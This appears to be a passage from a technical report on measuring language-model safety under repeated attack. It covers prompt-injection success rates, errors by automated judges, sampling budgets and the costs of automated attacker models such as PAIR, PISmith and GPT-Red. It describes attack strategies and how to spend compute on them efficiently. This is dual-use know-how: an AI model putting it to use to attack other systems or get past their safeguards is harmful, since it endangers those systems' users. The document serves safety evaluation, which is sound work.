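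Anthropic and OpenAI report attack success rates after several attempts for *prompt injection*, which hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. Gray Swan ran the tests, using about 1,800 attacks from its public contests. The rate for Fable 5.1 was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports rates after 15 attempts of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

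These 15 attempts are probably drawn from a pool of strong attacks rather than repetitions of one attack. Anthropic's figures add up to 7,124 runs for 1,804 attacks, or about four runs per attack. OpenAI describes its result as covering 15 attempts per scenario, and Anthropic's version had 37 scenarios with about 49 attacks each. The published rate therefore seems to be the chance that at least one of the 15 attempts succeeds. This is a sensible model of an attacker who switches to another attack after a failure, but it doesn't show whether somebody would succeed by sending the best attack 10,000 times.

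The result for Fable 5.1 also depends on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the success rate of a single run would be 0.02% to 0.16%. The actual interval is wider because runs of the same attack tend to have the same outcome. Anthropic's safeguards passed 23% of the runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the figures describe the customer product more than the new model itself.

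For conversations in which an attacker adapts over several turns, OpenAI reports how often the model stays safe in all n attempts, which equals 100% minus the attack success rate at n attempts. OpenAI plots this rate against n to show how quickly protection declines with repeated attempts, which a single refusal rate can't show. For example, OpenAI's account of the preparations for Astra gives a refusal rate of 91.5% on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but readers can't tell from that figure alone how often at least one of ten attempts would succeed.

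### What money can speed up

Samples from a fixed set of probes don't depend on each other, so a tester with enough hardware can draw them all at once. The LongSearchEval agents ran for 1,037 hours in total, about 39 minutes per run. The runs would have taken 43 days one after another, but running 100 at a time could cut that to under half a day. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per computer-use task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At 40 minutes each, 299 runs would take more than eight days in sequence, but not much more than 40 minutes in parallel. An outside evaluator may still have to wait, because providers limit how many requests a customer can send per minute.

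Adaptive attacks have a minimum duration that extra hardware can't remove. Anthropic's automated attacker receives the result of each request, blocked or not, before it generates the next one. If each request takes 30 seconds, a run of 400 takes more than three hours. Running eight attackers in parallel produces eight results in that time but doesn't finish any of them sooner. Human attackers have the same limitation and can't work continuously. Hiring more of them adds variety, but 14 testers with a day each can't replace one who needs two weeks to understand a system.

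Fixing a failure also takes calendar time and makes earlier results out of date. Once the developer retrains the model or changes a filter, clean samples from the old version no longer count towards a bound for the new one. OpenAI put Astra through rounds of internal and external attacks and repairs, then tested it against jailbreaks from earlier periods and ran new automated attacks. Repeating known jailbreaks takes few resources and quickly shows whether a repair worked on them. New attacks are also needed to check whether the repair created a new weakness or whether a slightly different attack still works.

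Suppose each round takes one day of sampling, three days of expert review and five days of repairs. Five rounds then take 45 days. Doubling the computing budget would save two and a half days, while halving the review time would save seven and a half. If the developer runs the full set of samples in every round, it pays for the full set five times. A cheaper plan is to use small samples on early versions, where failures are still common and easy to find, and save the large ones for the final version. Anthropic ran its tests of harmful requests on the final version of Fable 5.1. But if late testing finds a failure in the last week, the developer must either delay the release or accept the risk.

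Continuous access for outside testers relieves some of the time pressure. OpenAI's work with AISI on safeguards against biological misuse began in May 2025 and covered both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI describes it as ongoing rather than tied to one launch. Testers who already know the safeguards can start attacking a new version immediately.

### What the rules require

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code calls for them to give evaluation teams adequate time, staff and computing power, but it doesn't set a number of samples per probe. Anthropic's compliance framework covers both this code and California's law on frontier AI. Under it, the company has external evaluators test different versions of a model, including some without safety training, and uses their findings in its decisions about risk and release.

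A sample can cost half a cent or four dollars, so any fixed number of samples would be hard to justify for every kind of test. But the word "adequate" is so vague that a developer that draws ten samples per probe and one that draws 3,000 could both use it to describe their resources.

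## Grading errors and the cost of confirming rare failures

The sample counts so far assume a judge that never makes mistakes. Real judges have a *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless samples they mark as failures, and a *false-negative rate*, the share of real failures they mark as harmless. A false-positive rate of 0.1% hardly matters when half of a probe's samples are failures, but when failures are rare it can change the result, because false positives may outnumber real failures.

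Suppose a probe has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 and the judge has a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. In 10,000 samples there will be about one real failure, and the judge will also flag about ten harmless samples. The apparent failure rate is 0.11%, eleven times the true one. A million samples would contain about 100 real failures and 1,000 false positives, so the estimate would be more precise but still about eleven times too high.

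For half of the judge's flags to be correct, its false-positive rate must be about as low as the failure probability. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, gives the general rule. If 1% of cases are real, a classifier must be 99 times as likely to flag a real case as a false one for half of its flags to be correct. If 1 in 10,000 cases is real, it must be 9,999 times as likely.

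False positives distort attack success rates over many attempts even more, because a single flag counts as a success. With this judge, a model that never fails would have an ASR@1,000 of 63% and an ASR@10,000 of almost 100%.

This casts some doubt on the 10,000-sample experiment of Angell and colleagues, who used one automated judge and list its errors as a limitation. The judge flagged at least one Olmo-3-7B answer on 56 of the 313 questions. A false-positive rate of 2 in 100,000, uniform across questions, would produce about that many flagged questions even if the model never failed. For Llama-3.1-8B, a rate of about 1.3 in 10,000 would be enough to explain the number of flagged questions. At least some of the flags are real, since the paper prints a Llama answer that sets out steps for making a fake passport, but it is unknown how many.

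### Correcting the observed rate

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. If a is the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate, the judge flags a share of samples equal to

r = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

Solving for the true failure probability gives

p = (r − a)/(1 − a − b).

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. In the example, if the judge misses no failures, subtracting the false-positive rate of 0.1% from the observed 0.11% leaves the true failure rate, 0.01%.

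The false positives add noise even when the error rates are known exactly. Estimating this failure probability with a 10% relative standard error would take a million samples with a perfect judge and about 11 million with the judge in the example.

In practice the tester has to estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set of samples that people have also graded. Suppose the judge flags ten of the 10,000 harmless samples in this set. The estimated false-positive rate is then 0.1%, and its standard error, 0.03%, is three times the failure probability that the tester wants to measure. Subtracting this estimate from the rate at which the judge flags the target's samples leaves mostly noise, and the result can even be negative. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Drawing more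 samples from the target does not shrink the part of the uncertainty that comes from the calibration set.

People would have to grade 400,000 samples to reduce that standard error to half the true failure probability. They could get the same precision by grading 40,000 of the target's samples directly. So when the judge's false-positive rate exceeds the failure probability, calibrating the judge takes more human work than having people grade the target's samples themselves.

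Real calibration sets are much smaller than this. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked their judge against human labels on 600 answers to jailbreak attempts. The judge flagged 8 of 354 harmless answers, a false-positive rate of 2.3% (95% interval 1.1% to 4.4%), and missed 58 of 246 real jailbreaks, or 23.6%. If it flagged 2.5% of a new model's answers, the failure rate corrected for these errors would be about 0.3%. But the corrected rate would be 1.9% if the false-positive rate were at the bottom of its interval, and zero if the false-positive rate were at the top.

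The leaderboard doesn't depend on such small rates. It counts a jailbreak as universal only if it works on at least 75% of 72 requests in one domain, which a false-positive rate of 2.3% would almost never produce by accident. Missed successes matter more, because a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would fall short of the threshold about a third of the time if the judge missed each success independently 23.6% of the time. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may have found more jailbreaks than the judge counted.

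### How often judges are wrong

Published error rates for automated judges vary widely. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges with the majority verdict of human labellers on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of its flags were wrong. Three general chat models prompted to act as judges were wrong in 6% to 19% of their flags, but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), the best judge had false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9% on two human-labelled datasets.

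These false-positive rates are roughly 2,000 to 3,000 times the rate of 2 in 100,000 that would explain all the Olmo-3-7B flags. This is probably because plain refusals are easy to grade and make up nearly all of a long run on a well-behaved model, while validation sets contain many more borderline answers. A tester therefore can't apply a false-positive rate from a published validation to a different mix of samples.

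The error rates also depend on the attack and the target. Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 models and had two widely used judges grade the same 5,269,564 answers. The two judges' grades gave attack success rates that differed by up to 25 percentage points for a single attack and 24 for a single model. At least one judge must have been wrong, but the comparison can't show which without human labels.

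Beyer and colleagues also re-examined a comparison between OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. An automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's answers and 78.9% of Claude's as safe, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.004). Human graders rated 92% and 90% as safe, a difference that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.38). The judge rated fewer answers as safe than the human graders did for both models, and the gap was larger for Claude.

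They recommend checking about 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defence. This takes little work and would probably reveal a bias of this size. But it can't validate a judge for rare failures, because a judge with a false-positive rate of 3% could still grade 100 harmless answers without a false alarm.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic results. It uses 6,642 human labels for answers from four open models under five kinds of attack, all of them answers that StrongREJECT, the judge Angell and colleagues used, had already flagged. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did only slightly better than chance. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

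The coin-toss result exaggerates the problem for ordinary grading, because the sample left out most clear refusals. When failures are rare, however, the flagged answers are the ones a tester has to sort through. Few studies of repeated sampling do this by hand. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), another study of Best-of-N attacks, compares two automated judges and says that a human audit of its repeated samples has yet to be done.

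### Answers that look harmful but don't work

Some disagreements about grading come from different definitions of failure. For example, a model may agree to help but give wrong instructions. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAV, a judge designed to detect such answers. SEAV splits an answer into steps, checks each step against web searches, works out which steps depend on others and whether they are in a workable order, and then scores how usable the whole answer is.

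Wu and colleagues applied SEAV to multi-step answers that four public datasets had labelled as successful jailbreaks. SEAV rejected 26 of 51 from JailbreakBench (51.0%), 17 of 49 from WildGuardMix (34.7%) and 15 of 68 from GPTFuzz (22.1%), but none of the 77 from JailbreakQR. Most of the rejected answers contained factual errors or faulty procedures. These figures measure disagreement with the original labels, and nobody independently determined whether SEAV or the labels were right.

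SEAV also makes mistakes. Wu and colleagues tested it on 154 answers in which models gave deliberately wrong instructions instead of refusing. SEAV accepted 42.2% of these answers as jailbreaks, while five other judges accepted 57% to 96%. Its reported accuracy on 262 ordinary answers with human labels implies that it accepted about 13% of those labeled unsuccessful.

Whether a wrong answer should count as a failure depends on the claim being tested. Useless instructions are a failure if the claim is that the model refuses, but not if the claim is that it gives attackers no practical help. Wu and colleagues say that for some requests, such as those for chemical weapons, any answer other than a refusal may have to count as a failure. A tester who changes the definition of failure halfway through a campaign changes the failure probability, even though the target model is the same.

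### Grading in two stages

Grading 1,000 answers with SEAV costs about $200 and takes about nine hours if they are graded one after another. Grading 10,000 samples this way would cost $2,000, and expert review of all of them at $5 each would cost $50,000. The usual way to save money is to have a cheap judge screen every sample and send only the flagged ones to a costly judge or an expert. In the example with one real failure and ten false alarms, the expert reviews 11 samples for $55. Wu and colleagues propose this kind of arrangement for SEAV but haven't measured the savings.

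If the cheap judge misses few failures, the number of reviews is approximately n(p + a), where n is the number of samples, p is the failure rate and a is the judge's false-positive rate. When failures are rare, nearly all of the review budget goes on false alarms, so the budget grows with n and a. At a false-positive rate of 5.8%, confirming the single real failure would take about 580 reviews and cost about $2,900.

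A second automated judge can reduce the number of flagged samples that a person must review. If the two judges' errors are independent, their false-positive rates multiply, but so do the shares of real failures that they catch. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives an example in which 5% of samples are real failures. The first judge catches 90% of them and has a false-positive rate of 30%, while the second catches 85% and has a false-positive rate of 10%. Adding the second judge raises the share of flags that are correct from 14% to 57%, but lowers the share of failures caught from 90% to 76.5%.

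The extra judging can require very few additional calls. In a job-skills labelling project described in *Grading the Unannotated* (2026), a second model re-examined 31,557 items that the first had passed and downgraded 6,449 of them. This added about 1% to the number of calls.

Using several judges to confirm a failure helps less when their errors are not independent. *Agentic Security* warns that two prompts to the same underlying model tend to fail on the same inputs. Different models can also make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when all the other judges were wrong about an answer, the remaining one was usually wrong too. An expert check is therefore hard to avoid at the final stage, at least for any failure that will decide whether a model is released.

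### Failures that the judge misses

Two-stage grading removes false alarms, but no one rechecks the samples the first judge passed. If that judge catches a share s of real failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n samples with no detected failures rises from about 3/n to about 3/(ns).

| Judge | Share of real failures caught | Clean samples needed to exclude a 0.1% failure probability |
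|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 100% | 2,995 |
| Trained classifier (Gao) | 97.4% | about 3,080 |
| FAR.AI's judge (Timm and colleagues) | 76.4% | about 3,920 |
| Best prompted chat model (Gao) | 65% | about 4,610 |
| Worst prompted chat model (Gao) | 6% | about 49,900 |

The table assumes that the judge has the same chance of catching every failure. If the judge always misses one kind of failure, taking more samples will not reveal it. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customer transactions, found that one judge recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. It concludes that a reported failure rate of zero does not limit how high the true rate could be unless people have independently labelled some of the samples.

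Testers can look for failures that the judge missed by auditing some of the samples it passed. When failures are rare, a random audit has to be large, because the zero-failure bound applies to it too. Ruling out a hidden failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 readings, as many as grading the whole test by hand. Auditing the samples that the judge passed with the least confidence is a better way to find misses, but it doesn't by itself show how many remain.

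Another option is to measure the judge's misses on failures from weaker models, as Timm and colleagues in effect did. They audited 100 random answers from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after review, found no real jailbreaks. All their evidence about misses therefore comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, and the judge may do better or worse on the rare failures of a more robust model. The 23.6% is probably also too low for Gemini and Grok, because the judge had flagged half of their sampled answers, likely a larger share than in the full run.

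The direction of the errors varies from judge to judge. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of attacks on agents, people audited equal numbers of apparent successes and failures. Every error they found was a failed attack graded as a success. The researchers caution that the audit doesn't rule out missed successes.

Human graders make mistakes too. Timm and colleagues' labellers initially marked five of the 100 GPT-5.5 answers as jailbreaks that the judge had missed, and a blind second review reversed all five. People can also become less alert when there is little to find. In a field experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), image labellers missed more positives when 20% of the feedback images were positive than when 50% were. An auditor reading thousands of refusals encounters failures at a rate far below 20%. Mixing in known failures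 would probably help, and would show what share of them the auditor catches.

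## Dividing a budget between new prompts and repeated samples

Better judging makes each sample more expensive, so a fixed budget buys fewer samples. The tester can spend it on more probes, better probes or more samples per probe, and the right mix depends on the aim. Estimating an average failure rate requires many probes that resemble real use. If the aim is to find any failure at all, the tester should use the most effective probes, although *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) points out that relying on a few effective strategies can make the probes less varied. If the aim is to bound each probe's failure rate separately, the threshold sets how many clean samples each probe needs, and the budget determines only how many probes get them.

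### Estimating an average rate

Suppose a tester picks K probes at random from a large population and draws m samples from each. Chance affects the result twice. The chosen probes may be worse or better than typical, and each probe's samples may contain more or fewer failures than its failure probability implies. Let σ_b² be the variance of the failure probability between probes, and σ_w² the average variance of a single sample within a probe, which is p(1 − p) for a probe with failure probability p. The observed failure rate of one probe then has variance σ_b² + σ_w²/m, because averaging m samples reduces only the second part. Averaging over K probes divides both parts by K:

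σ_b²/K + σ_w²/(Km).

With a budget B, the tester can afford K = B/(c_prompt + m·c_sample) probes, where c_prompt is the cost of writing a probe and c_sample the cost of drawing and judging a sample. Substituting this for K and multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on m. One grows in proportion to m and the other shrinks in proportion to 1/m. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

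m = √((c_prompt/c_sample) × (σ_w²/σ_b²)).

If a probe costs $1, a sample costs $0.01 and the within-probe variance is four times the between-probe variance, the best number of samples per probe, m, is √(100 × 4) = 20. The table shows what $1,200 buys at these prices.

| Samples per probe | Probes | Total samples | Variance compared with the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,188 | 1,188 | 3.5 times |
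| 10 | 1,090 | 10,900 | 1.07 times |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 1 |
| 40 | 857 | 34,280 | 1.07 times |
| 100 | 600 | 60,000 | 1.4 times |
| 299 | 300 | 89,700 | 2.8 times |

A rough guess at m is good enough, since using half or double the best value raises the variance by only 7%. A value that is too large or too small by a factor of ten or more raises it much more.

The variance ratio is harder to know than the prices. It equals (1 − ρ)/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same probe, so a ratio of 4 means a ρ of 0.2. When failures are rare, the ratio depends heavily on how they cluster. For example, two populations of probes might both fail 0.1% of the time on average. In one, the failure probabilities have a standard deviation equal to their mean, so the ratio is about 1,000 and, at the same prices, the best m is 316. In the other, one probe in 100 fails 10% of the time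 and the rest never fail. The ratio is then about 9 and the best m is 30, because the main risk is choosing too few of the bad probes.

Agent scenarios are expensive to write, which favours running each one more times. A scenario that takes an eight-hour day to write at $150 an hour costs $1,200, while an average web research run costs $1.84, including judging. With a ρ of 0.5, the best m is about 25. The earlier plan of 204 scenarios with five runs each would cost about $247,000, while 177 scenarios with 25 runs each would give the same precision for about $221,000. Probes from a public collection, by contrast, cost almost nothing. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) analyses a similar estimate with free prompts and concludes that one response per prompt is best.

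In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tested ways to divide a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that used the same number of calls first on more questions and then on rewordings.

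Messing also analysed 141 answers from a safety benchmark, where disagreement between judges accounted for most of the variance and repeated calls for less than 0.5%. In those repeated calls, a judge regraded the same answer, so they don't show what resampling the target would have added. They do suggest that money is better spent on a second judge than on a second verdict from the first. Using three judges and three wordings of the grading prompt cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with five wordings and eight repeats cost 120 times as much and cut the error by only another 5%.

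All of this assumes that the tester wants to generalise beyond the chosen probes. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement of statistical guidance for AI evaluations, distinguishes performance on a fixed benchmark from performance on the wider population of similar questions. If the tester cares only about a fixed list of N probes and runs K of them, the between-probe term is multiplied by 1 − K/N, as *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows for comparisons between judges. When the tester runs the whole list, the term is zero and only repeated samples can reduce the error.

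Probes don't all need the same number of samples. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes a small pilot followed by *Neyman allocation*, which gives each question samples in proportion to the standard deviation of its results. A probe that fails half the time would get about five times as many samples as one that fails 1% of the time. However, this method can miss rare failures. After ten pilot samples, a probe with a 1% failure probability has a 90% chance of showing no failures. Its estimated standard deviation would then be zero, so it would get no more samples. Testers who use this method for safety should guarantee every probe a minimum number of samples after the pilot.

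### Finding any failure

An attacker needs only one success, so the average over probes matters less than the best chance the budget can buy. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, treat this as a problem of dividing compute. The attacker chooses a number of steps T for improving the prompt and a number of samples N to draw from the target, and tries to get the most harmful answer possible. If every step costs C_step and every sample C_sample, the limit is

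T·C_step + N·C_sample ≤ B.

One study applied five existing attacks to four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two of which had extra defences, using the first 100 requests in the HarmBench benchmark. Most such attacks normally use nearly all their compute to improve the prompt, then generate a single answer with greedy decoding. Moving compute from prompt improvement to sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points at equal compute, and cut the compute needed for equal success by up to a factor of 100. Sampling throughout the attack and sampling only at the end gave similar results.

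This is mostly because a step takes far more compute than a sample. One step used as much compute as 35 to 392 samples of 256 tokens, depending on the attack, with a median of 92. At that median, an attack of 250 steps uses as much compute as 23,000 samples before it draws its one answer. Stopping after 50 steps and drawing 200 samples would use about a fifth as much. Also, only two of the five attacks consistently improved on the prompts they started with. Beyer and colleagues found that drawing 100 to 200 samples matched the standard attacks' results with the least compute.

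Sampling alone can still fail on most requests when a model is resistant. On a version of Llama 2 7B with stronger safety training, sampling each unmodified request 1,000 times succeeded on only 9% of requests. The most effective attack reached 54% with 50 samples per request, but its 250 steps used roughly 100 times as much compute as the 1,000 plain samples. Both approaches mostly failed on a Llama 3 model with a different defence, where plain sampling succeeded on 9% of requests and the attack on 13%.

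Judge errors also affect these results. Two people checked 400 flagged answers, and the judge was correct on 59% of those from the single-answer attacks and 54% of those where it had flagged only one of a request's samples. Correcting for these errors lowered one attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 65% to 62% with 50 samples and from 32% to 25% with one. The correction seems to treat errors on the same request as independent, so the 62% is too high if the judge tends to misread the same kind of answer every time.

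The price ratio also applies only to short answers. A reasoning model that writes about 5,000 tokens per sample would make sampling about 20 times more expensive. If the cost of a step stayed the same, the middle value would fall from 92 samples to between four and five, and improving the prompt would look like a much better use of the budget.

Counting attempts instead of compute also favours attackers that improve. In *Red-TTT* (2026), an attacker that learned from its results needed 120 attempts on Llama-3-8B, and a fixed attacker needed about 17 times as many to reach the same success rate. Attempts are scarcer when a provider limits requests or bans suspicious accounts, while compute matters more to a developer testing its own model. A full budget has to include both, and its compute has to include judging. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts the compute used by the target, the attacker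 model and the judge at each step. Beyer and colleagues' formula has no term for judging, so it somewhat understates the compute that large samples need.

### One wording or many

Drawing thousands of samples from one wording can miss a failure that a slightly different wording would reveal within a few samples. Angell and colleagues used Grok-3 to write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful questions. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated failure probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in eight million to 28%. The smallest figures are importance-sampling estimates of events too rare to count, so their exact size is uncertain.

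A direct check on 100 of the questions supports the general finding. The table gives the share of questions that produced at least one harmful answer in 100 samples.

| Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The comparison leaves out the samples needed to find the worst paraphrase. Angell and colleagues drew 500 from each of the 25, or 12,500 per question. But a tester can benefit from the worst paraphrase without identifying it. In the Phi-4 example, 100 samples of the original prompt would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including a failure. Four samples from each of the 25 paraphrases, also 100 in total, would have at least a 57% chance, even if only the worst paraphrase ever failed.

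If failure probabilities vary between wordings and new wordings are free, a fixed number of samples is most likely to find a failure when each one uses a different wording. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, proves this for attacks that send many randomly varied copies of a prompt, then considers the case where each new copy adds a cost. For one small Qwen model, the best number of samples per copy was about four when preparing a copy cost as much as one sample, and about nine when it cost as much as four samples.

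These numbers are only a rough guide for paraphrases. Biroli tested small changes that preserved the meaning and explicitly limits the claim to those. In a human audit, only 14% of the answers his main judge flagged on that model were harmful. Still, a short paraphrase written by a language model probably costs no more than a few samples, so a handful of samples per wording seems a sensible way to start a search. A tester who finds a bad wording can then sample it many times to measure its failure probability.

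### Moving on after every attempt

A tester with a set of probes has to decide which one to sample next. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, propose a rule called *reset-and-discard*. The tester tries each item once, then removes it from the queue if the attempt succeeds or moves it to the back if it doesn't. For a red team, a success is a confirmed failure of the target.

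The rule works because each clean sample, meaning one without a failure, is evidence that the probe is less likely to produce one. Suppose half the probes have a failure probability of 50% and the other half 1%, and the tester can't tell which is which. The first sample from a probe has a 25.5% chance of showing a failure. After one clean sample the chance falls to 17.4%, and after two to 11.0%, so the best probe to sample next is always the one with the fewest clean samples so far. Meir and colleagues prove that sampling each probe once per round is optimal for any mix of difficulties, provided that samples are independent and there is no penalty for switching between probes.

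In a test on recorded runs of a coding agent on 266 real software problems, reset-and-discard needed an average of 182 attempts to solve 10% of the problems, while a policy that stays with each problem until it is solved needed 6,448. Across all the targets tested, from 5% to 25% of the problems, reset-and-discard needed 17 to 36 times fewer attempts.

Meir and colleagues name safety testing as a possible use but ran no red-teaming experiment. Their proof should also hold for a fixed set of probes, because it doesn't depend on what counts as a success. The saving probably won't be the same size, since few red teams would keep sampling one probe indefinitely without a failure. A more realistic baseline samples each probe until its first failure or until it reaches a limit, such as 10,000 samples, then moves to the next. With the same limit, both policies eventually find the same failures at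 the same total cost. Reset-and-discard finds the easy failures earlier, which helps if money or time may run out.

Discarding saves money compared with drawing the full 10,000 samples from every probe, but it saves least on robust models, which need the most samples. In Angell and colleagues' experiment, Olmo-3-7B produced a flagged answer on 17.9% of questions, so discarding those questions could have saved at most 17.9% of the samples. The saving could have been far larger for Llama-3.2-1B, which produced a flagged answer on 99.5% of questions.

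False positives do more harm here than in ordinary sampling because a single one permanently removes a probe. Meir and colleagues prove that reset-and-discard keeps its advantage over other ways of ordering independent attempts as long as the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates add up to less than 100%. All of these methods can still perform badly, however. On a set of 500 exam questions, a checker with a 25% false-positive rate and a 5% false-negative rate reduced the share correctly solved after 2,500 attempts from 87.0% to 63.1%. When failures are rare, most discards could be mistakes, so an expert should confirm each flag before the red team removes the probe.

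Reset-and-discard also suits only one aim, which is to find as many failing probes as possible. It stops sampling a probe at its first failure, so it measures that probe's failure probability poorly. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) instead describes a method that keeps returning to prompts it cannot yet place above or below a threshold. On one jailbreak benchmark, after as many samples as there were prompts, this method had tried only 26% of them, whereas reset-and-discard would have tried them all. Reset-and-discard also leaves every surviving probe with the same number of failure-free samples. If the tester fixes the number of rounds in advance, the zero-failure bound applies to each survivor, with the usual correction for testing many probes.

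## Automated attacker models and their costs

A language model can write thousands of probes for a few dollars. Used as an attacker model, it can also infer from the target's reply why a probe failed and revise it. These attacker models differ mainly in how much of their cost comes before the first real attack.

Prompted attackers need no preparation. PAIR, a widely used example, gives an ordinary language model the target's last reply and prompts it for a better probe. TAP does the same along several lines of revision at once. Both start from scratch on every request, but revising probes still uses queries more efficiently than guessing independently. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) compared a prompted attacker that could learn from each result with one that could not, giving both the same number of queries to a GPT-5-series model. The attacker that could learn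 succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of queries.

When an automated attacker is trained with reinforcement learning, most of its cost comes from training. The attacker writes probes and receives a reward when one succeeds, and the training program adjusts the attacker's weights to make similar probes more likely. Training takes GPU time and thousands of queries to the target model, but the trained attacker needs few attempts per request.

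Strategy-building agents usually leave the weights alone. They store notes or program code from earlier attacks and reuse whatever worked.

### When preparation pays for itself

Suppose an attacker costs F to prepare and v per case, where a case is one harmful goal in one scenario. A prompted attacker costs nothing to prepare and u per case. Over N cases the prepared attacker is cheaper if F + N·v < N·u, which means

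N > F/(u − v).

In *PISmith* (2026), training an attacker to write prompt injections took 15,000 queries to the target, and each case then took ten more.

| Attacker without training | Target queries per case | Cases at which PISmith needs fewer queries |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 43.8 | 444 |
| TAP | 48.3 | 392 |
| Search with a fixed list of strategies | 114.2 | 144 |

These break-even points apply to a single target model. If a tester has 100 cases for each of ten models and has to train a new attacker for each model, PISmith needs 16,000 queries per model and PAIR about 4,400, so PISmith's total stays higher however many models are tested. If one trained attacker worked equally well on all ten, PISmith's total would fall below PAIR's at the fifth model.

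The attackers also differ in success rate, which the formula doesn't account for. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists success rates on GPT-5-nano of 100% for PISmith, 8% for TAP and 1% for PAIR. If PAIR used about 44 queries per case on this target as well, it would need roughly 4,400 queries per success, and PISmith would have used fewer queries in total after four successes. Training an attacker is therefore easiest to justify when the target resists simple attacks.

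Counting queries to the target model leaves out the cost of hardware. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) trains a small program to choose instructions for the attacker, and one simulation took 70 to 120 GPU-hours, or $140 to $240 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. Training the attacker in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) took about 15 hours for each pass through the training data.

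OpenAI's GPT-Red is far more expensive. Wallace and colleagues trained it with about as much compute as the company spends on reinforcement learning for a production GPT-5 model. OpenAI can spread that cost over many uses, since it has trained every production model since GPT-5.2 on attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors. The benefit again came on hard targets. On ten data-theft tasks, GPT-Red and a GPT-5.5 without its attack training progressed at a similar rate through the easy ones, but GPT-Red kept progressing after GPT-5.5 stalled.

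### What strategy searches cost

Wang and colleagues built PIMiner, an agent that writes up successful prompt injections as strategy files. It learned from 40 scenarios on each of four models, making at most ten attempts per scenario, or 1,600 in total. The calls to the target models cost about $20. Wang and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning, where 10,000 queries to a model such as GPT-5 can cost more than $100.

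The $20 excludes the cost of running the attacker and its two helper agents, on the assumption that the tester already has a Claude Code subscription to run them. At list prices they would add about $127, including $115 for the attacker, bringing the total to about $147. The $100 for reinforcement learning excludes the GPUs that train the attacker. PIMiner clearly needs fewer target queries, but these figures don't show which method is cheaper overall.

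*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) uses a coding agent that repeatedly edits the program that generates the attacks and keeps an edit if the results improve. *AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) has GPT-5 design complete attack systems, three per generation for ten generations, and carries the best one forward.

| Search | Setting | Published cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
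| PIMiner | 40 scenarios on each of four models | $20, plus about $127 without a subscription | Reusable strategy files |
| AutoRISE, standard run | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 3; 3 hours | $41 | 579 successes in 1,341 samples ($0.07 each) |
| AutoRISE, frontier run | GPT-5.4 and o4-mini; 12.4 hours | $75 | 258 successes in 5,097 samples ($0.29 each) |
| AgenticRed | One open model of 7 or 8 billion parameters; 5 days | $500 to $1,000 | A system that succeeds on 96% to 100% of requests to that model |

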